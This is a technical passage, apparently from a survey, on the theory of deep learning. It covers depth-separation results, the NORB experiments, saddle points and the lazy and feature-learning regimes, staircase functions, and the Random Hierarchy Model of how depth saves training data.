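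Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result from labels at chosen points to the average error over a whole range of inputs, and to more kinds of unit, including the maximum operations in convolutional networks. For every k there is a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. This shows an advantage for depth only when k is fairly large. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 units and the shallow ones have at most 1,024, so their failure is unsurprising. At k = 20 the deep network has 24,012 units, and networks with 20 layers and about a million units still can't approximate it that closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the depth of the deeper network grows only as the square of the shallower one's.

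### One extra layer

Telgarsky's theorem compares networks of very different depths, while Eldan and Shamir's main result is about adding a single layer. For inputs with d coordinates, they construct a function that depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute it. Groups of units in the first layer approximate the square of each coordinate, and the second layer applies a function of one variable to the sum of these squares, which is the squared distance. The width this requires grows as d to the power 19/4. With one hidden layer, the width must grow exponentially in d for virtually every activation function in use, however large the weights are.

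A unit in the first hidden layer responds only to changes along one direction. The Fourier transform describes a function as a sum of waves with different directions and frequencies, and the waves for one unit all lie along a single line through the origin. Weighting by how often each input occurs widens this line into a narrow tube. Eldan and Shamir chose a target with many high-frequency waves spread evenly over all directions. In high dimensions, far from the origin, each tube covers an exponentially small share of these directions, so a network needs exponentially many units to cover a substantial share of them.

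### What a depth separation does and does not show

Results like these, called depth separations, prove that some functions need far fewer units when a network has more layers, but they don't show that recognising a dog is one of those functions. Håstad's theorem on logic circuits shows that for every depth k, some functions have small circuits of depth k + 1 but need exponentially large ones at depth k. Bengio and LeCun concluded from it that most functions with a compact deep form would need a very large shallow one, which doesn't follow, because the theorem only provides examples. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Telgarsky's result mirrors circuit theorems like Håstad's. However, a function that is hard for shallow circuits can be easy for shallow networks, as parity shows.

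Depth can't help with most functions. Telgarsky also proved that if one labels a large enough set of points at random, then with high probability a network of any given size and depth will get at least a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. The number of points required grows with the network's size and depth. A small deep network can express only a tiny, special set of functions, so the argument for depth depends on Premise 1, which places real tasks in that set. LeCun and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of composition depend on the data having "an appropriate componential structure". They support this premise with familiar examples, such as edges forming motifs and sounds forming words, but don't measure how compositional the data are.

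The size of a separation also depends on how one measures a network's complexity. No weight in Telgarsky's folding network needs to be larger than 4, but each fold doubles the slope, so k folds give a slope of 2ᵏ. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures complexity by a norm in which this stretching accumulates from layer to layer, instead of by the number of units, and by this measure the advantage of depth disappears for the sawtooth. Shrinking each fold to keep its norm small doesn't restore the advantage. If the tent's peak is only 1/6 high, the next copy never receives an input above 1/2, where it would fold, so composing the copies gives just one small tent. Telgarsky had already warned that an analysis based on slopes could erase the benefit. Eldan and Shamir's example is less vulnerable because, for ReLUs, both its slope and the weights of the network that computes it grow only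 as a power of d.

### The cluttered toys

The 2007 talk also presented experimental evidence from NORB, a dataset of photographs of 50 toys in five categories (four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars). A pair of cameras took the photographs from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting. The researchers used half of the toys for training and the other half for testing. In the harder version, they varied the toys' position, size, rotation, brightness and contrast, placed them on cluttered backgrounds with other toys at the edges, and added a sixth category for images with only background. This version had 291,600 image pairs for training and 58,320 for testing.

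LeCun compared a convolutional network with a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel classifier that is trained to find the widest-margin boundary between classes and has a convex loss.

| Classifier | Input | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | pixels | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | pixels | 7.8% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | features from the network's second-to-last layer | 5.9% |

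The third row rules out other explanations for the difference between the first two, such as Gaussian SVMs being poor classifiers or their loss being a bad choice for this task. The researchers trained the convolutional network, removed its last layer, and trained an SVM on the remaining 100 activations. The type of classifier and the convex type of training were the same as before, although they retuned the kernel width and penalty. The SVM's error fell by 37.4 percentage points when it received learned features instead of pixels. Replacing the network's own last layer with the SVM reduced the error by only 1.9 points, or 1.3 if we use the 7.2% that Bengio and LeCun report for the network after 14 passes through the data. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from the features.

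The SVM did so badly on raw pixels because a Gaussian kernel compares whole pictures pixel by pixel, and most pixels in these pictures show clutter. LeCun and colleagues describe the same difficulty with dogs. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can look almost identical. The gap between the SVM and the network was much smaller on an easier version of NORB, where centred toys on plain backgrounds left less irrelevant variation to ignore. The SVM's error there was 11.6% and the network's was about 6%.

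Convexity did not make training faster either. On the cluttered pictures, the SVM took 10,944 minutes to train, scaled to a 1 GHz processor. The network's error was down to 16.4% after a single pass, which took 420 minutes on the same scale.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having a hierarchy of features, because the convolutional network also differed from the SVM in learning its features and in having a structure designed for pictures. As a partial check, Bengio and LeCun list error rates on handwritten digits of 1.60% for a network with one hidden layer, 1.53% for a network with two, and 1.40% for a Gaussian SVM, while convolutional networks reached 0.80% or less. Adding a second layer without the convolutional structure barely reduced the error on this task. A fairer test of premise 2 on NORB would have included a shallow network with learned local filters.

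### Expressible is not the same as learnable

A harder objection than universality is that all these theorems are about the best possible weights, and training may never find them. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, write that it "remains unclear" how the gaps in approximation translate into gaps in sample complexity for networks that learn by gradient descent. (They go on to prove such a gap for one family of hierarchical functions.)

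A small deep network has few weights, so a modest number of examples is enough to single out a good setting of them, which answers part of the objection. Telgarsky makes this point using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, it grows only as a power of the width and depth, so a network that expresses a function with exponentially fewer units also needs fewer examples. But this argument depends on a procedure that can find the best weights, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

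The folding construction also uses tall, skinny networks, and LeCun warned in the talk that optimisation would be "horrible" for these and not too bad for short, fat ones. He also said that gradient descent is least reliable when a network is just large enough for its task, and that the remedy is to make it much larger than necessary. This weakens the argument from efficiency, because the smallest network that can express a function may be a poor choice for learning it.

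In 2007, Bengio and LeCun admitted that deep networks, apart from convolutional ones, had generally done no better than networks with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. They described experiments in which researchers first trained each layer without labels, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for ordinary training. This significantly reduced the test error compared with starting the same architecture from random weights. Both versions could express the same functions, so the difference had to come from where training started and which weights it reached.

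## How does gradient descent find useful features on a non-convex loss?

Good weights are of no use unless training reaches them, and there were reasons to think it wouldn't.

### Why people expected training to fail

In 1988, Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can fit a given set of examples. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find the best weights for every training set. But the proof only shows that some training sets are hard, and those may look nothing like photographs or text.

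Parity is a more specific case in which gradient descent may fail. Suppose each input has d entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the entries in some hidden subset. A small ReLU network can compute this label, and Gaussian elimination can recover the subset from about 2d examples. But *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it* (Theodosis) sketches a proof that gradient methods need exponentially many steps.

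The useful part of each gradient entry is the average product of the label and g(x), the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. The 2ᵈ possible subsets produce labels that are uncorrelated with each other, so g's squared correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². Each squared correlation is therefore, on average, 1/2ᵈ of that total, which for d = 30 is less than one part in a billion. The gradient is then almost the same whichever subset produced the labels, so following it reveals almost nothing about the subset.

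The proof applies to gradients averaged over many examples. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues point out in *The staircase property* (2021) that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, but only in a network designed for that purpose.

In deep linear networks, every local minimum is a global one, as Baldi showed for two layers of weights, so the older worry about local minima is unfounded there. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes the other points where the gradient is zero. The data define a list of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output, and its strength measures how closely the two go together. With four modes and two hidden units, there are six ways to choose which two modes the hidden layer carries. Carrying the two strongest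 gives the global minimum. The other five choices are saddle points, because gradually swapping a weaker mode for a stronger one that is missing lowers the loss.

That is reassuring about non-convexity as such, but these networks can only compute linear functions.

### Does high dimension make local minima rare?

A popular explanation is that ordinary networks have too many weights for gradient descent to get stuck in a local minimum. At a point where the gradient is zero, the loss may curve up or down in each direction, and a local minimum requires it to curve up in all of them. If each of 10,000 directions had an independent 50% chance of curving up, the probability of a minimum would be 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰, and almost every zero-gradient point would be a saddle.

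This argument fails even if its conclusion about saddles is right. The curvatures are not independent, since they all come from the same weights and data. More importantly, gradient descent moves downhill rather than picking zero-gradient points at random, so it tends to leave saddles and stop at minima, however rare they are.

A simple example of a non-convex loss is the sum of N copies of one curve, one for each weight. The curve has two valleys of unequal depth with a hump between them, so its slope is zero in three places. The whole loss then has 3ᴺ zero-gradient points, of which 2ᴺ are local minima and only one is the global minimum. With N = 100, about one zero-gradient point in 4 × 10¹⁷ is a minimum, yet gradient descent still ends in a minimum from almost every start. If each weight has an even chance of starting on the deeper valley's side of the hump, the chance of reaching the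 global minimum is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. As N grows, minima become a smaller share of the zero-gradient points, and gradient descent becomes less likely to reach the best one.

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin (2014) argues that network losses resemble the random functions that statistical physicists study. In those functions, zero-gradient points with a high loss usually have many downward directions, so nearly all the minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin also argues that what looks like a local minimum during training is often a plateau around a saddle. This argument is better than one about only the number of minima because it also considers their loss, but it depends on network losses resembling those random functions.

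Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found a simple case where high dimension doesn't prevent bad local minima. They studied a network that sums the outputs of k ReLUs and learns to match another network of the same form, whose weight vectors are all perpendicular, so a perfect solution exists. They gave a computer-assisted proof that for k between 6 and 20, the loss can have local minima that are not global, no matter how many input dimensions there are. In high dimensions, nearly all target networks of these sizes lead to such minima. In their experiments, training was likely to end in one, and more likely for larger networks.

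These minima were much less of a problem when the trained network had slightly more units than its target. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) studies several infinite families of them and proves that adding two units turns them all into saddles without creating new bad minima. One extra unit is enough for one of the families.

If we copy a hidden unit at a point where the gradient is zero, and split its outgoing weight between the original and the copy, the network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The extra unit can still help, because the two units' weights can now change separately, which may lower the loss in a way that one unit couldn't. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this construction to convolutional and attention layers. Any zero-gradient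 point of a narrow network reappears in every wider one, and under mild conditions the narrow network's best solution becomes a saddle if the wider network can do better. So extra weights help when they provide units that the solution doesn't strictly need, as LeCun advised in 2007, but adding dimensions doesn't guarantee an improvement by itself.

Training can still be slow when the obstacles are saddles rather than minima. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) summarize earlier results on this in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. Plain gradient descent from random starting weights almost never ends at a saddle with a clear downward curvature, but it can take exponentially long to get past a series of them. Random perturbations or noisy gradients make escape efficient under certain conditions.

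The saddle at the origin can also be flatter in deeper networks. Adding a third weight to the two-weight network gives

L = 0.25 (1 − w1·w2·w3)²

Near the origin, the loss is roughly 0.25 − 0.5·w1·w2·w3, so all its second derivatives at the origin are zero. The loss falls if all three weights grow together, but a method that looks for downward curvature at the origin won't find any.

### The lazy regime: convergence without new features

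With enough extra width, one can prove that gradient descent fits the training data. Many of these proofs use Jacot and colleagues' neural tangent kernel. If θ is the list of all the weights and θ₀ is their starting values, then near the start

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the rate at which the output changes with each weight. These rates depend on the input but stay the same during training. The approximate model is therefore a weighted sum of fixed features, one per weight, and training it is convex, as with the kernel methods for digits. Its kernel is the dot product of two inputs' lists:

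K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The approximation holds while the weights barely move, and a wide network can fit its data with very small movements. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from n hidden units, each of order 1, divided by √n. This is the usual scaling because random contributions partly cancel, leaving a sum of order √n. To change the output by 1, the sum must change by √n. If all the contributions change in the helpful direction, each needs to change by only 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units.

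Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, explain why theorists have made the most progress on the lazy regime. The loss is approximately convex throughout the region that training passes through, so theorists can prove strong convergence guarantees and apply existing theory on how kernel methods generalise. Bantzis et al. consider our understanding of this regime "essentially complete", but note that some functions can be learned only outside it.

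So convergence is easiest to prove where the network learns no features. These theorems show that a network can fit its data despite a non-convex loss, but they can't explain how a dog detector develops. They also suggest that networks need more examples than they actually do, especially when the task is hierarchical. The lazy regime still matters in practice, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to lazy.

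### How initial scale and parametrisation bring feature learning back

Dividing the output by the width n, instead of √n, lets a wide network leave the lazy regime. To move the output by 1, the hidden units' contributions must then change by n in total, so each must change by an amount of order 1. This requires the hidden units themselves to change. Theorists first worked this out for networks with one hidden layer and later for any depth, in a set of scaling rules called the Maximal Update Parametrisation.

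The output multiplier also matters in networks of ordinary width. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 ReLUs is trained to match the output of one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. They multiplied the summed output of the 200 units by α/200. With α = 0.1, the weight vectors grew and turned until they clustered around the directions of the three target units. With α = 30, the weight vectors hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

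The two-weight network shows the same contrast, this time because of its starting weights. For very small steps, w1² − w2² stays constant, so we can calculate where training ends. Starting from (10, 0), it ends with w1 at about 10.0005 and w2 at about 0.1. The hidden activation w1·x changes by 0.005%, and nearly all the change is in the output weight. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), both weights end at 1, so the hidden activation grows tenfold. Both runs reach zero loss. The tangent kernel for this network is (w1² + w2²)·x·x′, and its coefficient goes from 100 to 100.02 in the first run and from 0.02 to 2 in the second.

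Training a network with one hidden layer shows three kinds of behaviour, depending on a scale α that multiplies all the starting weights, as Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alternating Gradient Flows*. Very large α gives the lazy regime. At α = 1, hidden features change substantially, but in ways that are hard to describe simply. With α far below 1, training spends long periods near saddle points and learns one part of the task after another. Bantzis and colleagues add that, besides small starting weights, large learning rates, noisy gradients, a penalty on large weights and long training with cross-entropy can lead to the feature-learning regime.

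### Why stronger patterns come first

The small-weight case is useful because theorists can sometimes solve it exactly. Saxe and colleagues did this in 2013 for a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, assuming uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of average products of each target output with each input. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the modes and their strengths.

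With suitable starting weights, each mode behaves like a separate two-weight network. One number, a, measures how strongly the mode's input pattern feeds into the hidden layer, and another, b, how strongly the hidden layer feeds its output pattern. Their product u = a·b has to reach the mode's strength s. If a and b start out equal, then

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. While u is small, its growth is proportional to u itself, so it grows exponentially at a rate that depends on s. As u approaches s, growth slows down and stops. Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives the time at which u reaches half its final value:

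t = (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

If u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ, and one of strength 1 does so at about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weak mode has reached less than 1% of its final value, so for a while the network behaves almost as if only the strong pattern existed. Smaller starting weights delay learning, but a mode of strength s always takes (τ/2s)·ln 81 to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, which is 0.55τ for the strong mode. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

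This ordering comes from having two layers. If one layer of weights connects the inputs directly to the outputs, every mode starts at zero, follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), and reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, regardless of its strength. Both networks can compute the same linear functions and end at the same solution, but in the two-layer network each weight's gradient contains the other layer's weight as a factor.

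Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that keep the modes from interacting, but simulations that started from small random weights also followed the formula closely. A network whose hidden units had S-shaped activation functions did too when trained on the same data, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same solution to explain why networks, like children, often learn broad categories before narrow ones. One of its examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, leaves and petals). With one input unit per item, the modes and their strengths are as follows.

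| Mode | Strength | Halfway, with u₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| what all four items share | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items and helps predict several properties, while the distinction between canaries and salmon involves only two items and two properties.

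During training, the network makes an error that nothing in the data supports. After it has learned the first two modes but not the third, which separates the canary from the salmon, it gives both the animal average of 0.5 for "can fly". Learning the third mode then raises the prediction for the canary to 1 and lowers the one for the salmon to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, and prove that the network without a hidden layer never goes through such a stage.

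The pattern in the four items holds more generally. Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, where each property had a small chance of changing along every branch. The modes matched the branches of the tree, and broader distinctions were always stronger. But the network learns the strongest modes first, not necessarily the broadest ones. If items in neighbouring categories tend to have opposite properties, a middle level such as birds against fish can become stronger than the level above it, and the network learns it first. A category can also be too weak to learn. In a noisy table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, the network can pick out a category of 40 items that share 40 properties if the signal is about as strong as the noise, but not a much smaller category.

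The data and the order of learning are hierarchical, but the features aren't yet, because a linear network doesn't build what it computes for canaries from what it computes for animals. It computes both modes as weighted sums of the inputs, in the same hidden layer.

### The staircase: how a learned feature exposes the next

For features that depend on earlier ones, we need a non-linear task. Abbe and colleagues used inputs of +1 and −1 and compared two targets of this kind:

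- x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3
- x1x2x3

Both include the same three-way product, but only the first has simpler terms leading up to it.

The network in their theorem has units that square a weighted sum, and every layer receives the raw inputs as well as the previous layer's features. Suppose a unit combines an earlier feature h with a raw input xⱼ, using weights α and β. Its output is

(αh + βxⱼ)² = α²h² + β²xⱼ² + 2αβ·h·xⱼ

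and the last term contains the product of the two. With squared error, gradient descent increases β from near zero if the average of (remaining error) × h × xⱼ is not zero. An average over random signs is zero unless every input in the product cancels, since xⱼ² = 1. For the first target, this gives a sequence.

| Earlier feature h | Error still to explain | Input with a non-zero average | Feature that forms |
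|---|---|---|---|
| the constant 1 | x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | x1 | x1 |
| x1 | x1x2 + x1x2x3 | x2 | x1x2 |
| x1x2 | x1x2x3 | x3 | x1x2x3 |

In the last row, for example, the average of x1x2x3 · x1x2 · x3 is 1. Before the network has a feature for x1x2, no unit of this kind receives any signal about x3. (Because x1 is also a raw input, a squaring unit can pick up x1x2 from the start, so a learned feature is strictly necessary only for the third term.)

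When the target is x1x2x3 alone, the first layer learns nothing. It squares weighted sums of inputs, which gives products of at most two inputs, and the average of x1x2x3 times any of these products is zero. The second layer therefore has nothing to combine with x3.

Abbe and colleagues call a target a staircase function if every term with two or more inputs contains another of the target's terms with exactly one input fewer. The non-zero coefficients must also be neither too small nor too large. They proved that a suitable network can learn any such function in a number of steps and examples polynomial in the number of inputs and terms. Their procedure trains one layer at a time, unlike the usual practice.

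They also used ordinary training on a five-layer ReLU network with shortcut connections and 30 inputs. On a staircase function whose terms run from x1 to the product of the first ten inputs, the error fell almost to zero, and the network learned the terms in order of length. When they trained the same network with the same settings on the ten-way product alone, it did no better than guessing.

A product of three inputs on its own is slow to learn but not impossible, and it is much easier than a product of ten. With 30 inputs, there are 4,060 possible triples but about 30 million possible sets of ten. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard networks learned a product of k out of n inputs, in a number of steps that was roughly n raised to a power proportional to k. The networks succeeded suddenly, after gradual progress that didn't show in the loss curve.

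*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* turns this into a measure called the leap, the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn together to get from one term to the next. The staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has a leap of 1, x1 + x1x2x3 has a leap of 2, and x1x2x3 alone has a leap of 3. The paper conjectures that with d inputs, training time grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, the staircase would take on the order of a million steps and x1x2x3 alone a billion. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks trained with a modified method on certain functions of Gaussian inputs.

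Here gradient descent builds complex features out of simpler ones because each simple feature reduces the loss by itself and strengthens the gradient signal for the next one. The update rule needs no information about the later terms. This only works if the data contain the intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary gradient training fails to learn a long staircase with its lower half missing, even though other algorithms can learn it efficiently.

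### From saddle to saddle

When a network learns linear modes or staircase terms, the loss stays flat, drops, and then stays flat again. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the weights are close to a saddle point on each plateau. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to explain this pattern with a single mechanism.

Kunin and colleagues divide the hidden units of a two-layer network into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. On a plateau, the active units can reduce the error no further, so it hardly changes. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction that correlates best with this error, while its size grows much more slowly. When one becomes large enough to affect the output, the active units readjust and the loss drops. The remaining dormant units then begin to align with the new error. They used this account to predict the order, timing and size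 of the drops in several kinds of network. In networks trained to add numbers modulo p, for example, it predicts that units tuned to different frequencies appear in order of how strongly each frequency contributes to the target. They proved that the account becomes exact for one simple kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but there is still no general proof.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the early stages are simple. Two hidden units with identical weights stay identical, and for many kinds of unit, one with zero weights stays at zero. A wide network in such a state computes only what a narrower one could, and training can leave that state only by amplifying some small deviation from it. From small starting weights, training often follows these states closely, so the network behaves as if it had one unit, then two, then three. This would explain much of the simplicity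 bias, the tendency of gradient training to learn simple predictive features first. Simple means few bends in the function for a ReLU network, few kernels for a convolutional network and few heads for an attention layer.

The units develop at different times for two reasons. In linear networks, stronger modes grow faster in every unit, so the data set the order. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, the starting values matter more. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, the first reaches 1 at time 49, when the second is still below 0.02. Widening a linear network therefore has little effect on its plateaus, but adding heads to a simplified attention layer shortens them because the largest starting values are closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later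 plateaus in the linear network but not in the attention layer.

The stages depend on the set-up. Networks with S-shaped tanh units probably don't show them in general, and neither do networks with large random starting weights. With starting weights of intermediate size, the plateaus fade, but networks still learn roughly in order of complexity.

Ordinary networks also learn simple predictors first. Theodosis describes measurements in which a linear classifier could account for all of a network's accuracy early in training. This stopped being true only when the linear classifier was close to its limit. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data. A complex feature makes the description longer, so it must improve predictions enough to offset the added length. With more examples, there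 are more predictions to improve. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew, in the order this predicts.

Analyses of the whole sequence of saddles mostly cover linear or two-layer networks. For deep non-linear networks, theorists mainly understand the first step away from the origin. Bantzis and colleagues proved that along the fastest escape route in deep ReLU networks, the later layers are nearly rank one, so they pass on little more than a single direction, and their ReLUs have almost no effect. A few early layers can have higher rank. The guarantee strengthens only with the fourth root of a layer's position, so it is most informative for very deep networks. If training takes this route, the first thing a deep network learns makes little use of its depth. They conjecture that this bottleneck gradually widens at later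 saddles.

Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activation functions and squared error. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total depth. If the first r layers start with weights of scale ε and the others with weights of scale 1, the plateau's length doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. For ε = 0.01, these factors are about 5 for r = 2, 100 for r = 3 and 10,000 for r = 4. Training stops when the computing budget runs out, so a feature whose plateau lasts longer than that never appears in the finished network.

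Their result also shows that a single drop in the loss can involve several features. When a network has a single output and its target combines several non-linear features, the network learns all of them together in the first escape, in fixed proportions. The theory also requires some correlation between the target and the raw inputs. The staircase meets this condition through its first term, but x1x2x3 alone does not.

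Nobody has yet proved that a deep non-linear network goes through such a sequence from start to finish. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists this as an open problem. Zhang and colleagues raise a related question that matters for hierarchies of features, namely which layers gain units when a deep network uses more of them to fit a more complex function.

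## How much data does depth save when the task is hierarchical?

The staircase functions show how learning one feature can help a network learn the next, but they don't measure how many examples depth saves. Measuring that requires a task whose hierarchy is known exactly, and nobody knows the exact hierarchy of photographs or text. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates its data from a known tree.

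### The curse of dimensionality

A learning method that relies only on nearby inputs having similar outputs needs a training example close to every new input to be accurate. With P examples in d dimensions, the distance to the nearest one shrinks only as P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. That factor is 4 in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in 50 dimensions, the estimate Cagnetta and colleagues cite for the effective dimension of ImageNet.

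This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Networks learn from far fewer pictures than it would require, so the pictures must have some further structure that the networks exploit. The Random Hierarchy Model tests whether a hierarchy is enough to explain how networks learn from so few.

### A small example

The model starts from a class label and rewrites it as a string of s high-level symbols, using one of m equally likely rules. It then rewrites each symbol as s symbols from the level below, again in one of m ways. After L rounds, the string has d = s^L symbols and becomes the network's input. Each level has its own alphabet of v symbols. The rules are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. No two symbols share an expansion, so every string comes from exactly one label.

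Here is a case with two classes, three symbols per level, and s = L = m = 2.

| Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| class 1 | AB | BC |
| class 2 | CB | BA |
| A | ab | ca |
| B | bb | ac |
| C | cb | ba |

To generate an example of class 1, we might pick AB, then ca for A and bb for B, which gives the string cabb. Replacing ca with ab gives abbb, which also belongs to class 1. Cagnetta and colleagues call groups like ab and ca synonyms, because they stand for the same higher-level symbol.

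A network given cabb has to work backward from the letters to the class. The first letter doesn't determine which symbol the first pair stands for, since c can begin ca (an A) or cb (a C). If the first pair is a B, the network must also identify the second pair to determine the class.

There are two classes, two rules for each, and two ways to write each of the two resulting symbols, so this grammar produces 16 strings. With n_c classes, the general number is

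P_max = n_c · m^(1 + s + … + s^(L−1)) = n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))

In most of the experiments, the rules used every possible combination of symbols, so every string of length d was a valid input. This excludes several other explanations for how the networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. The inputs don't lie on a low-dimensional surface, the label depends on all d symbols, and changing a single symbol can change the label, so the task isn't smooth.

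### Shallow and deep networks on the same task

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy, making them wide enough to fit all their training examples, so they could fail only on new inputs. They used the Maximal Update Parametrisation so that even very wide networks would learn features.

Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs. Deep convolutional networks did much better. Their test error stayed high as the training set grew and then dropped steeply. Cagnetta and colleagues recorded the number of examples at which the error fell below a tenth of what guessing would give, and found that it closely followed

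P* ≈ n_c · m^L

Varying the alphabet size v separately made no difference. Since L = log_s(d), we can write m^L as d^(ln m / ln s). The requirement therefore grows as a power of the input length d, while P_max grows exponentially with d. With s = 2 and n_c = m = v = 8, the two formulas give these values.

| Levels L | Input length d | Possible inputs | n_c · m^L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
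| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

With three levels (L = 3), a deep network needs about one in 4,096 of the possible inputs. But the experiments with one hidden layer covered only L = 2, where the formulas differ by a factor of 8, so the much larger gap at L = 3 relies on extrapolating the shallow network's formula. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves a guarantee for deep learners on this model but describes the separation from shallow networks as a conjecture. However, the shallow networks in the experiments faced an easier test, since they only had to reduce their error to 70% of the rate from guessing.

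The convolutional networks also benefited from filters that covered exactly the groups of s symbols that the rules produce. Deep fully connected networks lack this structure and needed roughly s^L times as many examples. For the three-level task, that would be about 32,768 examples, still only 0.2% of the possible inputs. So most of the saving doesn't depend on building the tree's shape into the network.

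The data saving depends on learning features, so a deep architecture with the right connections is not enough. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained the matching convolutional architecture in the lazy regime, where hidden features stay as they started, by using its neural tangent kernel, again for L = 2. With small training sets, the kernel's error followed that of the feature-learning network, because it too can use simple correlations between parts of the input and the label. But its error didn't go to zero even when the training set included nearly all possible inputs.

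### How a network could find the synonyms

In the small example, one can find the synonyms by counting how often each pair appears in each class. In the first position, ab and ca occur only in class 1, cb and ba only in class 2, and bb and ac equally often in both. This separates the six pairs into A, C and B, although the hidden symbols never appear in the data. Synonyms always have the same class frequencies, because the choice between them is the last step and doesn't affect anything above it in the tree.

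With few examples, chance variation hides these frequencies. In the case with three levels and eight symbols, once the class is fixed, three successive choices among eight rules determine the pair at a given position. The 8³ = 512 possible sequences of choices lead to 64 different pairs, so each pair results from 8 sequences on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from 8 by about √8, or 35%. These differences distinguish one group of synonyms from another.

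A training set of P examples contains, on average, P/512 examples with a given class and a given pair in that position (8 classes times 64 pairs). Random sampling changes this count by a relative amount of about 1/√(P/512). The noise is as large as the signal when P/512 = 8, which means P = 4,096. In general, the two are equal when

√(mv / m^L) = √(n_c·mv / P), so P = n_c · m^L

The deep networks needed this number of examples. The factor mv appears on both sides, which is why the alphabet size doesn't matter. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) explains the formula simply: each rule the network hasn't yet worked out between a group of symbols and the label averages over m choices, and so multiplies the required number of examples by m.

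Once a layer represents synonyms identically, the next layer in effect receives a string of high-level symbols. In our case, the string shrinks from eight symbols to four, and the tree from three levels to two. By the same formula, the remaining problem needs only 512 examples, and the one after that 64. The lowest level is therefore the hardest to learn, and a training set large enough for it is large enough for the others. A network with one hidden layer can't repeat this step because it has no later layer.

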